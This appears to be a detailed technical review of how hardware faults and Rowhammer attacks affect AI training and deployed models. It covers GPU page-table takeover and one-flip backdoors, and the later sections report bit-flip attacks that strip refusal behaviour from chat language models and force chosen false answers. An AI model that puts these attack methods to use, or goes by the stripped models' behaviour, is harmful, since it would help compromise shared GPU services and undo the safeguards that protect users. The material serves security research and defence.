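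Altenbernd and colleagues repeated the bit-flip experiment on their 60-million-weight model separately for each of its 5 forward and 10 backward matrix-multiplication kernels. Faults in the forward pass almost never changed the final loss measurably. Faults in the backward pass sometimes raised the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's size, from its usual 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, and in a few runs to infinity.

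*LLM-PRISM* ranks the stages differently. Its 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models simulated a permanent defect in one of 16 GPUs. Wrong forward outputs and wrong input gradients did the most harm, while wrong weight gradients did little. The forward results probably differ because the simulated defects caused larger errors. They corrupted whole patches of a result, in some runs at every step, whereas Altenbernd's team flipped one bit position in one small part of the chip.

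The paper attributes the mild effects of weight-gradient faults to momentum and to averaging across GPUs. Averaging alone can't explain why these faults are milder than errors in activations and input gradients, because in data-parallel training those errors also reach the weights only through weight gradients, which the GPUs average. A better explanation is that an input-gradient error spreads to all earlier layers. Xia and colleagues also found that corrupting the gradients passed between components was harmful almost everywhere in the layer.

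Real defects mostly disturbed the gradients far less than these injected ones. In their second experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a model with the dimensions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and reset the faulty machine's weights to the healthy ones after every step to isolate the error that a single step adds. The difference between the faulty and healthy machines' gradients reached 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's size on the worst machine and never exceeded 4 percent on the other 14.

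### Averaging across machines

Averaging protects well against moderate errors but poorly against extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model compute similar gradients for some weight, and an exponent bit flips in one of them. A flip that enlarges that gradient 256 times makes the average about 25 percent too large, which is hardly more than ordinary noise. Flipping the next higher exponent bit enlarges the gradient 65,536 times and makes the average 66 times too large. A flip one bit above that makes the average more than four million times too large. If the faulty copy produces NaN, the average is NaN however many healthy copies there are.

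One faulty GPU can disrupt even a large training run. Lei and colleagues describe a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs in which silent corruption caused pronounced spikes in both the gradient norm and the loss. The engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed the job.

### What Adam does with one enormous gradient

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v, and its two running averages forget an outlier at different speeds.

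Consider one weight late in training, when the correction that Adam applies to its averages in the first steps no longer matters. Its gradients have long had about the same size *g*, so *v* is about g². The run doesn't use gradient clipping, which scales down oversized gradients. Now one gradient arrives 10,000 times too large. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and leaving out the small contribution of earlier gradients:

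m ≈ 0.1 × 10,000g = 1,000g

v ≈ 0.05 × (10,000g)² = 5,000,000g²

m/√v ≈ 1,000 / 2,236 ≈ 0.45

The weight moves by about 0.45 of the learning rate, less than the full learning rate it would move if all its recent gradients had agreed. An even larger gradient would give the same step, because the error enlarges *m* and √v in the same proportion. The step is limited to (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, which is 0.45 times here but 3.2 times with β₂ = 0.999. Since *m* fades gradually, the weight keeps moving the wrong way for a while. In total, it moves about 6 learning rates with β₂ = 0.95 and 32 with β₂ = 0.999.

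The bad gradient's share of *m* falls to the size of a normal gradient after 66 steps. By then *v* is still far too large, and √v divides every later step. After *k* further steps with normal gradients,

v/g² ≈ 1 + (1 − β₂) × 10⁸ × β₂ᵏ

Let the weight count as recovered once *v* is back within four times its normal value. At that point √v is at most twice normal, so the weight's steps are at least half their usual size. This requires the second term to fall to 3:

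β₂ = 0.95: k = ln(5,000,000 / 3) / −ln(0.95) = 14.33 / 0.0513 ≈ 280 steps

β₂ = 0.999: k = ln(100,000 / 3) / −ln(0.999) = 10.41 / 0.0010005 ≈ 10,400 steps

| Steps after the bad gradient | √v relative to normal, β₂ = 0.95 | √v relative to normal, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,236 | 316 |
| 100 | 172 | 301 |
| 200 | 13 | 286 |
| 280 | 2.0 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 192 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 10,410 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

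The bad gradient therefore does little immediate damage, but it nearly stops the weight from learning for a long time. Each tenfold increase in the error adds about 90 steps to the recovery with β₂ = 0.95 and about 4,600 with β₂ = 0.999. One stalled weight among billions makes no difference, but a fault that corrupts the gradients for a whole column of a weight matrix, or for a whole layer, can stall all the affected weights at once.

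If the gradient is large enough, its square exceeds the largest number the format can hold and *v* becomes infinite. Every later update to the weight is then zero, because *v* stays infinite even as it decays and dividing by infinity gives zero. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, a single corrupted gradient froze the weights in this way and training stalled entirely.

With clipping on, the same faults caused repeated bumps in the loss, but training continued. Clipping limits the norm of the whole gradient, not the size of each number in it. The limit was 1. Spread evenly over 60 million weights, that allows about 0.00013 per weight, so a single outlier can still be thousands of times larger than its neighbors.

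They also found that clipping itself can cause a problem when the gradient norm is infinite. Clipping multiplies all gradients by the limit divided by the norm, so every finite gradient becomes zero. The optimizer then updates all the weights using only momentum from earlier steps. In a large data-parallel job, one faulty GPU could waste the work of all the others for that step, although the team tested only a single GPU.

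### Different weights, and whether they are worse

In their third experiment, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty machines and let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps. The loss curves of all 15 faulty machines were nearly identical to the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy weights. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly until its first error, at step 450, after which its weights quickly diverged.

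The weights drifted at a similar speed on most machines, even though some machines made errors many orders of magnitude more often than others. The researchers conclude that an error mainly moves training onto a slightly different path, which then diverges from the error-free path even without further errors. If each error had pushed the weights a little further off course, the machines with more errors should have drifted faster.

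Drift of this kind doesn't show that a model is worse. Harmless differences between runs can have similar effects. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network layout between GPUs, which changes the order of additions, noticeably changed the loss. The team with the faulty machines also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained language model, on six question-answering tasks. On most of the machines, the results were about as accurate as on healthy hardware. The answers differed from those of the model trained on healthy hardware no more than when the team shuffled the training data differently.

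An experiment at ByteDance also supports the view that training absorbs small errors. Zheng and colleagues changed 10 percent of the values in a training run by 1 percent or by 10 percent. The loss differed by less than 5 percent at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. But a flip in even the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves a number, which is a much larger change, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of exponent flips.

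The simulated defects in *LLM-PRISM* were harsher, but 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the model and number format, still ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of normal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it also varied by up to 1 percent in fault-free runs. For the smaller model in bfloat16, 26.9 percent of runs crashed and 6.3 percent finished with a perplexity more than 1 percent from normal.

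A few of the surviving models performed very badly. In FP16, with a defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but one run in twenty ended above 192. In some surviving runs, the loss rose slowly without producing a NaN, so the usual check for NaNs would not have stopped them.

Some models with near-normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free ones on two language-understanding tests. This is the most direct evidence that drift can hide real damage, but it is limited. The tested model had only 355 million weights, and the 124-million-weight version was too weak to produce meaningful scores.

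### When training stops absorbing errors

Frequency matters a great deal. Altenbernd and colleagues injected the same severe backward-pass fault at different rates into runs of 1,000 steps, starting from ten different sets of random weights:

| Share of steps with a fault | Final loss (4.30 without faults) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

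Training evidently needs clean steps between faults to recover. *LLM-PRISM* also found no measurable harm when a defect was active in up to 1 percent of steps, but clear harm from 5 percent. Longer faults also did more harm in Altenbernd's experiments, where a one-step fault left the final loss at 4.30 and a fault lasting nine consecutive steps raised it to 4.35.

In longer runs, the team trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps and injected such a fault about every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The final loss was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than without faults. Fault-free runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. Faults were again far more frequent than operators report, but the setback per fault is still informative.

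Training settings also matter. Three of the researchers who compared faulty and healthy machines later trained a language model on 12 faulty machines, varying the learning rate and β₂. They counted a machine as significantly worse if its final loss exceeded the healthy result by more than 0.5 percent.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Largest increase in final loss | Machines significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
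| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | One run diverged | 5 of 12 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% | 6 of 12 |

Higher values of either setting also made training less stable on the healthy machine, and hardware errors made the instability worse. The poor result for β₂ = 0.999 fits the long recovery time in the Adam example, but the general instability could explain it equally well. Avoiding the risky settings has a drawback, because the highest learning rate also gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware.

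The same errors did the most damage during warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising and small changes in the weights have large effects. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 and kept the learning rate of 0.005, the largest increase in loss was 0.05 percent. Early faults in *LLM-PRISM* also did more harm than later ones. However, a smooth loss curve on healthy hardware didn't guarantee safety on faulty hardware. With another setting, training was stable on the healthy machine from step 3,000 onward, yet five faulty machines ended up significantly worse, by as much as 1.21 percent.

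Larger models could bring out faults that smaller ones didn't. One machine out of 12 made no errors with the standard model, whose layers were 2,304 numbers wide, but with a model 6,144 numbers wide it produced huge gradients and then NaN. Skipping the steps with NaN didn't stop the run from diverging after 1,500 steps, because the fault also caused errors that didn't show up as NaN. On the other 11 machines, model size made almost no difference to the final loss.

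An error near the end of training leaves no time to recover. Ma and colleagues saw loss spikes on several faulty machines while fine-tuning Mistral-7B on a multiple-choice question-answering task. When the spike came mid-training, training stabilized and the finished model was fine. On one machine the spike came near the end, and the finished model answered no test question correctly, which is worse than it would have done by guessing.

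### Crashes, spikes and spoiled checkpoints

Training can later correct errors in the numbers discussed so far, but gradient descent can't repair errors in the whole numbers that programs compute as positions and sizes. Zheng and colleagues describe two crashes at ByteDance that began with such errors, both in mixture-of-experts models.

In the first crash, the software had counted how many tokens each specialized part of the model should receive. A faulty GPU then made an error while marking where each token should go, so the data no longer matched the planned sizes. The program stopped three lines later with a shape error that pointed to correct code. The second crash came from the wrong remainder described earlier, in a division meant to keep each token's number within the vocabulary.

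Errors in the loss were harder to interpret. After an unexplained spike, ByteDance's engineers restarted a job from the same checkpoint until they had ten runs. Runs 1 and 2 spiked, which looked like a software bug. Runs 3 and 4 were normal, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked, but at different steps from the earlier failures. A software bug would normally cause failures at a consistent point, so the engineers stopped the job and took the machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

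A wrong value may corrupt training long before the loss spikes. When the team recorded all the intermediate values on a defective GPU, the first wrong value appeared well before any difference in the loss. The job keeps saving checkpoints in the meantime, and some contain the corrupted weights and optimizer state. The team estimates that if a defect visibly affects the loss only once in 10,000 steps, engineers should expect to wait about 10,000 steps to see it. By then the job would have saved ten or more corrupted checkpoints, so restarting from the latest one would bring the corruption back.

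## How repeated memory access flips bits (Rowhammer)

The wrong values in the last two sections mostly came from faulty arithmetic circuits, but Rowhammer can flip bits even in memory that meets its manufacturer's specifications.

### How one row disturbs another

To open, or activate, a row of DRAM, the memory controller raises the voltage on a wire that runs along the row. The cells in the next row are so close that they lose a little charge each time the row opens and closes. A few hundred activations do no harm, because the next scheduled refresh restores the charge. But if a program activates the row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the amplifiers read the opposite bit. Researchers call the activated row the aggressor and the row that loses charge the victim.

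The disturbance drains charge, so a given cell normally flips in only one direction. Cells in which a full capacitor stands for 1 flip from 1 to 0, while those in which it stands for 0 flip from 0 to 1. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports 347 flips from 0 to 1 and only 32 from 1 to 0 on one RTX A6000, the NVIDIA workstation card used in most of this research. Flips from 0 to 1 are more dangerous for a model because the highest exponent bit of nearly every weight is 0.

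The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues collected earlier measurements of this threshold and added their own for GDDR6. Hu and colleagues then measured it in GDDR6 with aggressor rows on both sides of the victim row, which disturb the victim twice as often.

| Memory | Activations needed for the first flip |
|---|---|
| DDR3 | 139,000 |
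| DDR4 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | 4,800 |
| HBM2, on laboratory equipment | About 20,000 |
| GDDR6, aggressor on one side | 12,300 |
| GDDR6, aggressors on both sides | About 8,500 |

The figures fall almost thirtyfold from DDR3 to LPDDR4, a trend that Hu and colleagues attribute to smaller capacitors and more tightly packed cells. Small differences between the figures mean little because the test methods differed.

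### Target Row Refresh and the attacks on it

Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), which became common with DDR4. A tracker inside the memory chip records which rows a program is activating heavily. During a scheduled refresh, the chip also refreshes the neighbors of those rows, which restores their charge before it falls too far.

The tracker can follow only a few rows. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues inferred a limit of 16 per bank. An attacker can therefore make the tracker miss some aggressor rows by activating many decoy rows as well. The TRRespass attack did this in 2020 and, according to Hu and colleagues, brought bit flips back on roughly 30 percent of DDR4 modules. Two years later, the Blacksmith attack caused many more flips by activating the aggressors more often than the decoys.

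Lower thresholds make decoys affordable. The A6000 refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and in that time the GPUHammer program could make about 393,000 activations in one bank. If it divides them equally, the number of rows it can bring to the threshold is:

DDR3's threshold: 393,000 ÷ 139,000 ≈ 2.8

The A6000's threshold: 393,000 ÷ 12,300 ≈ 32

At DDR3's threshold, the attacker could hammer only two rows often enough to flip bits, and a 16-row tracker would catch both. At the A6000's lower threshold, the attacker could hammer 32 rows, twice as many as the tracker can follow.

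Two newer defenses avoid this weakness. Under refresh management (RFM), the memory controller counts activations in each bank and gives a busy bank extra time to refresh threatened rows. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) keeps a count for every row, so decoys can't push a row out of the tracker. The standards for DDR5, HBM3 and GDDR6 include RFM, but Hu and colleagues cite research showing that CPUs with DDR5 don't use it. Other researchers have flipped bits in DDR5, including in modules that correct errors inside the memory chip.

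Two related effects don't fit the assumptions behind TRR. RowPress, described in 2023, disturbs neighboring rows by keeping a row open for a long time. It needs far fewer activations, so a tracker that detects frequent activation may miss it. ColumnDisturb, described in 2025, acts through the wires that run down the columns. It can reach cells many rows away, where refreshing the nearest neighbors doesn't help. The GPU attacks below use ordinary Rowhammer.

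### Why GPUs looked harder to attack

For about ten years, researchers studied Rowhammer almost entirely in memory attached to CPUs. GPUs seemed a poor target because they take about 300 nanoseconds to fetch a single value from memory, compared with about 60 for a CPU. Lin and colleagues calculated that a GPU program waiting for each read to finish could make only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. Spread over 16 rows, that is fewer than 7,000 per row, too few to flip bits in most memory. GDDR6 also refreshes its rows more often than most CPU memory, which leaves less time for hammering.

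Secrecy was another obstacle. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in the same bank, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the layout, and even privileged software can't see physical addresses on its GPUs. Nobody outside the industry knew how TRR worked in GDDR6, and there was no open test equipment for studying it.

The team solved the speed problem by issuing reads in parallel, since a GPU is slow at a single read but can have many in progress at once. This allowed about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's limit of about 700,000. The team used small differences in access time to work out which addresses shared a bank. It also matched its reads to the refresh schedule, which made TRR's behavior predictable enough to evade.

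### GPUHammer

The team tested an A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 and ECC switched off. They hammered four banks for 30 hours each and found eight flips, with at least one in each bank. Six flips went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The card has 384 banks, so the test covered about 1 percent of its memory. At the same density, the whole card would have several hundred weak cells, but testing the banks one at a time would take 480 days.

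The researchers then used four of the 0-to-1 flips to attack five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. They made 50 attempts for each flip on each model, which took about half an hour, and shifted the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table gives the worst result of the 50 attempts for two of the flips.

| Model | Accuracy before | Highest exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped |
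|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The models choose among 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would score 0.1 percent. A single flip had made them useless, and another of the four flips, which also hit the highest exponent bit, did the same damage. The last flip hit a fraction bit and had almost no effect.

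The damage depended on which bit of a weight the weak cell held. Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so a given cell always holds the same bit of some weight, wherever the model starts in memory. If that bit is the highest exponent bit, a flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The attacker didn't have to pick an especially important weight, because the most damaging of eight attempts cut the model's accuracy by more than 99 percent on average. The highest exponent bit is in the same position in bfloat16, so the same cells would threaten bfloat16 weights too. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips the team found landed on the highest exponent bit, so the damage was limited.

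The attack requires the two users' data to share a memory bank and ECC to be switched off. The attacker must also have already searched the card for weak cells, and the victim's software must reuse freed memory predictably, so that the attacker can influence where the weights go. The team relied on RAPIDS Memory Manager, a widely used allocator, and left NVIDIA's standard allocator for later work. Dividing the card's memory into separate partitions prevents the attack because the two users' data then never share a bank.

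Repeated attempts are also easier in a laboratory. A real attacker would probably have to wait for the victim to reload the model before each new attempt, and would get few chances against a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

### More flips on more cards

Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000 cards and found flips on 16. By hammering from both sides and on several banks at once, they averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte on the vulnerable cards, with a range from 233 to 4,051. The GPUHammer method also produced flips on all 16 cards, averaging 44 per gigabyte, so the original result of eight flips on one card was typical of the model rather than the result of an unusually weak card.

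In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on a related card, as well as errors that ECC could not correct.

### From damaged data to control of the GPU

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, took control of GPU memory by using bit flips to corrupt the data structures that keep programs' memory separate.

A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations using a page table. Each process has its own page table and can reach only the memory listed there. Only NVIDIA's driver may edit these tables. But they are stored in the GPU's DRAM along with the processes' data, and Rowhammer can flip bits in the tables too.

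Each entry in the table contains the physical location of one block of memory. If a bit in that location flips, the entry points to a different block. The attacker tries to make an entry in one of their own page tables point to another of their page tables. The hardware then treats that second table as the attacker's ordinary data, so the attacker can edit it to reach any location in the GPU's memory. One flip is enough because these edits are normal writes that need no hammering.

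The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, and each team had to get around that separation. Only 9.2 percent of the flips that Hu and colleagues found were in a suitable place, so the higher flip counts mattered. Once they knew a card's weak cells, their attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

GeForge corrupts the page directory, which is one level above the page tables and tells the hardware where to find them. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge caused 202 bit flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card.

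*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library while another process was using it, and to copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory. It also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 percent to zero. The models' weights were intact, so checking them would not have detected the change.

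### What the IOMMU stops

The GPU can also read and write the host computer's main memory to exchange data with the CPU. An entry in the GPU's page table includes a field that marks a location as GPU or host memory. An attacker who controls the table can change this field to try to access host memory.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that limits which parts of host memory each device may use. If it is on, the GPU can't reach arbitrary host memory, even with a corrupted page table. GDDRHammer and GeForge gained control of the host only with the IOMMU off, a setting that Lin and colleagues describe as common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

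Accounts differ on how much control GDDRHammer gives an attacker in that case. *GPUBreach*, a heise online news report, states that it doesn't lead to a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. Hu and colleagues showed that their program could read and overwrite a secret in another process's host memory. They didn't describe opening a root shell, but write access to all of the host's memory is enough to get one.

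The IOMMU can't protect anything inside the GPU, including the memory where the keys and weights were stolen and cuBLAS was changed. It also has to leave some host memory open to the GPU, because the NVIDIA driver and the GPU exchange information through shared buffers. In GPUBreach, the attacker writes false data into these buffers, and the driver accepts it as valid. Bugs in the driver then let the attacker write elsewhere in the operating system's memory and open a root shell with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA could close this route by fixing the bugs, but the GPU's own memory would still be exposed.

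### Why page tables matter more than weights in training

GPUHammer damaged models that were answering requests. A flipped bit is less likely to do lasting damage during training, because training often overwrites or corrects a wrong weight. The attacker can also make only the changes that the card's weak cells allow.

An attacker who controls the page tables no longer faces these limits and can change any weight or optimizer value, as often as they like, by amounts small enough to pass for normal training. ECC wouldn't detect these changes, because they are normal writes. The attacker could also make a healthy GPU behave like a defective one by altering the in-memory copy of cuBLAS, which training uses for much of its matrix multiplication. If engineers restored the weights from a checkpoint, the errors would return as long as the altered code stayed in memory.

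Root access to the host is worse still, since it exposes the training data, saved checkpoints and error-monitoring software. Having its machines to itself helps protect a large training run from other customers' programs, but a program confined to a separate user account or container on one of those machines could attempt the same attack.

None of the three teams attacked a training run, and they used workstation and gaming cards. Large models train mostly on data-center accelerators with HBM, so the risk to those runs depends on whether anyone can flip bits in that memory.

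### Which memory has shown flips

The table combines the published results up to early December 2026.

| Memory | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, DDR4, DDR5, LPDDR | Computers and phones | Flips |
| GDDR6 | RTX A6000 | Flips in all five GPU attacks |
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | Flips with GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | Flips with GeForge |
| HBM2 | Memory chips on laboratory equipment | Flips |
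| GDDR6 | RTX 3080, laptop version | No flips with GPUHammer or GPUThor |
| GDDR6 or GDDR6X | A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and several Ada-generation workstation cards | No flips with GPUThor |
| GDDR6 or GDDR6X | Eight RTX 6000 Ada cards | No flips with GDDRHammer |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM2e | A100 | No flips with GPUHammer |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, B100 and similar accelerators | No known test |
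| HBM4 | Rubin | No known test |
| GDDR7 | RTX 5090 | No known test |

A card's memory type doesn't determine whether it is vulnerable. The A6000 and the laptop RTX 3080 both use GDDR6 and come from the same generation of NVIDIA GPUs, but only the A6000 has shown flips. Individual chips have different thresholds, and their makers may use different versions of TRR. Some cards with GDDR6X may also use refresh management, which would help explain why the newer cards showed no flips.

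There appears to be no published case of Rowhammer flips on a GPU with HBM, but the evidence that HBM is safe is weak. The A100 test covered only four banks and used a method that found just eight flips on another card now known to have thousands, so somewhat more resistant memory could easily have shown none. The A30 test was stronger because it used GPUThor's much more intense hammering, but it covered only one gigabyte, and the team had designed the attack around the TRR in GDDR6.

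HBM2e and later versions also correct single flipped bits inside the memory chip, which protects the data but can hide from researchers how close the cells are to failing. The laboratory flips in HBM2 show that stacked memory is subject to the same physical effect, at a threshold less than twice that of the A6000. An attack on a data-center GPU would still have to evade its TRR and flip several bits in the same protected block. NVIDIA hasn't ruled out the risk, and its security notice, as Lin and colleagues describe it in *GPUBreach*, suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B100).

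## What flipped bits do to a trained model in use

Nothing corrects a flipped bit in the weights of a model in use, but most flips do little harm. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated flips in ResNet-18, an image-recognition model whose 8-bit weights take up 93 million bits. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while 13 chosen flips lowered it from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing. Random errors are mostly small and tend to cancel out when the network sums many products, but an attacker can choose errors that are large, hit sensitive weights and push the output in the same direction.

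### Ranking bits by their effect on the loss

To find those bits, attackers use the gradient, the same quantity that guides training. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the loss L changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

A flip ranks high if the loss is sensitive to the weight and the flip changes the weight a lot in the direction that raises the loss.

Quantized models like this ResNet-18 store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127 and multiply it by a step size shared across the layer. Suppose the step size is 0.01, a weight is stored as 5 (00000101 in binary), and its gradient is 0.2.

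| Bit that flips | New stored number | New weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lowest | 4 | 0.04 | −0.002 |
| Second-highest | 69 | 0.69 | +0.128 |
| Highest (sign) | −123 | −1.23 | −0.256 |

An attacker who wants to damage the model would flip the second-highest bit. Flipping the sign bit would change the weight twice as much, but in the direction that helps the model.

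The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so Rakin and colleagues used it to shortlist bits. Their program flipped the top-ranked bit in one layer, measured the actual loss on a batch of sample images, restored the bit, and moved to the next layer. After testing every layer, it reapplied the most damaging flip and repeated the search on the altered model. The attacker needs the weights to compute gradients, but needs only a few hundred unlabeled images.

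Repeating the ranking after each flip matters because flips interact. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that two flips that each helped the attacker could fail when combined.

### Floating-point and quantized weights

An attacker hardly needs to search for damaging bits in a model with floating-point weights. Hong and colleagues simulated single bit flips in 19 image models with 32-bit weights, testing every bit in the eight smallest models and a selection of bits in the others. In most models, 40 to 50 percent of the weights had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than 10 percent. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip cut accuracy by more than 90 percent.

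The share is close to half because of ReLU, a common function between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. Flipping an exponent bit can make a positive weight enormous, and ReLU lets the resulting huge output through. If the weight is negative, the output is usually a huge negative number, which ReLU changes to zero. When the team used a ReLU variant that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share in one model rose from 50 to 99 percent. An attacker who knows nothing about the model therefore has a fair chance of ruining it if the flip lands on a high exponent bit.

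Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, protects most of these vulnerable weights. In the example above, no flip could move the weight by more than 1.28, but an exponent flip in bfloat16 can turn 0.5 into 10³⁸. In one of Hong's models, which recognized handwritten digits, quantization cut the share of vulnerable weights from 50 percent to 1 or 2 percent.

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, showed that quantized models were still open to a physical attack. They mapped which cells in a computer's main memory could flip, then limited the bit search to flips those cells could produce. Within minutes, 2 to 24 Rowhammer flips per model brought 12 image- and speech-recognition models down to random guessing. The attacker had to know the weights and run an ordinary program on the same machine. The flips had to be precise because unplanned extra ones sometimes reduced the damage.

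### Backdoors from one flip or many

An operator would soon notice a model that only guesses. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. Early backdoor designs needed 12 or 84 exact bit flips in a small image model, more than an attacker could expect to achieve in real memory.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that reduces the number of flips needed to one. In a model with 32-bit weights, the attacker looks for a positive weight whose exponent field starts with 0 and contains exactly one other 0. Flipping that second 0 makes the exponent 01111111, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2. For example, 0.07 becomes 1.12. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead would wreck the model, and flipping a fraction bit would change the weight too little. The attacker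 then computes a faint image pattern that strongly activates the input to this weight.

In tests of OneFlip on four image datasets, the model gave the attacker's chosen result for an average of 99.6 percent of images containing the trigger, and its accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06 percent. The attacker needs the model's weights, a few sample images and a program on the victim's machine. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists OneFlip among the attacks that researchers have carried out with physical Rowhammer.

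Hammering real memory rarely flips only the intended bit. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran OneFlip with physical flips on three DDR4 memory modules. The attack worked well for a small ResNet on the module with the fewest weak cells. In the other five combinations of model and module, the attack success rate was 67 to 86 percent, and accuracy on normal images fell from more than 90 percent to between 53 and 78 percent. The rerun used the trigger size and hammering settings of the team's own attack, which may not have suited OneFlip. Still, unwanted flips are a problem for any attack that depends on one exact bit.

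ROBBIN takes the unwanted flips into account from the start. For each part of the model, it tests what all the flips at a memory location would do together, and picks locations where the combined effect helps the backdoor work. The attacker therefore needs a map of the victim's memory module as well as the weights. On all three modules, the attack success rate was about 90 percent, with accuracy of about 85 percent or more. Attacking the 8-bit models took between 70 and 434 flips.

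Much of that success came from the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image. In an unmodified ResNet, the patch alone produced the attacker's chosen class 62 percent of the time with 8-bit weights and 49 percent with 32-bit weights. Flipping bits on one module raised those rates to 95 and 90 percent.

### Language models

**Removing refusals.** Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Coalson and colleagues searched for bit flips that would make a model answer such requests while still performing normally on others. In simulation, flipping 5 to 25 bits in each of ten open models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion weights, made them answer 80 to 98 percent of the harmful test requests. The weights were in FP16, and most of the chosen flips were in the second-highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit changes a weight less drastically than flipping the highest one, so it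 does less damage to the model's general ability.

The team then attacked five of these models physically on an RTX A6000 with ECC off.

| Model | Flips | Harmful requests answered | Change in ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 19 | 91% | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 | 77% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 70% | −6.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 20 | 81% | −2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24 | 69% | −2.4 |

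All the flips came from two weak memory cells. The team assumed a shared platform that moves idle models out to host memory and back, which lets an attacker place different weights in the same weak cell. The attacker also needs the victim's weights, although some flips found on one model worked on others with the same architecture and initial training.

**Ruining a model with one flip.** *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) ranks only flips that keep a weight within the normal range of its layer. Among seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, a single simulated flip reduced every bfloat16 model's score to zero on two benchmarks. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent on one and 50 percent on the other, so the zeros suggest that the models no longer gave valid answers. The attacker again needs the weights. Each score is the worst of three attempts on only 100 questions, but a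 fall from around 70 percent to zero is too large to be a sampling error.

Quantization helped less than it had for image models. Flips in the 8-bit weights alone succeeded in 11 of 14 tests. But the widely used library that quantized these models leaves small components, such as normalization-layer weights, in floating point. When the search also covered these, one flip was enough in every test.

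**Changing selected answers.** Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried to make three language models give false answers to two questions and otherwise behave normally. For example, one model was to name William Henry Harrison as the first US president. This took 3 to 14 bit flips, depending mostly on the model. For one model, the number rose from 4 to 32 when the target answers were invented names instead of plausible ones. Finding which bits to flip required the full weights. The team then used Rowhammer to flip them on a computer with DDR3 memory.

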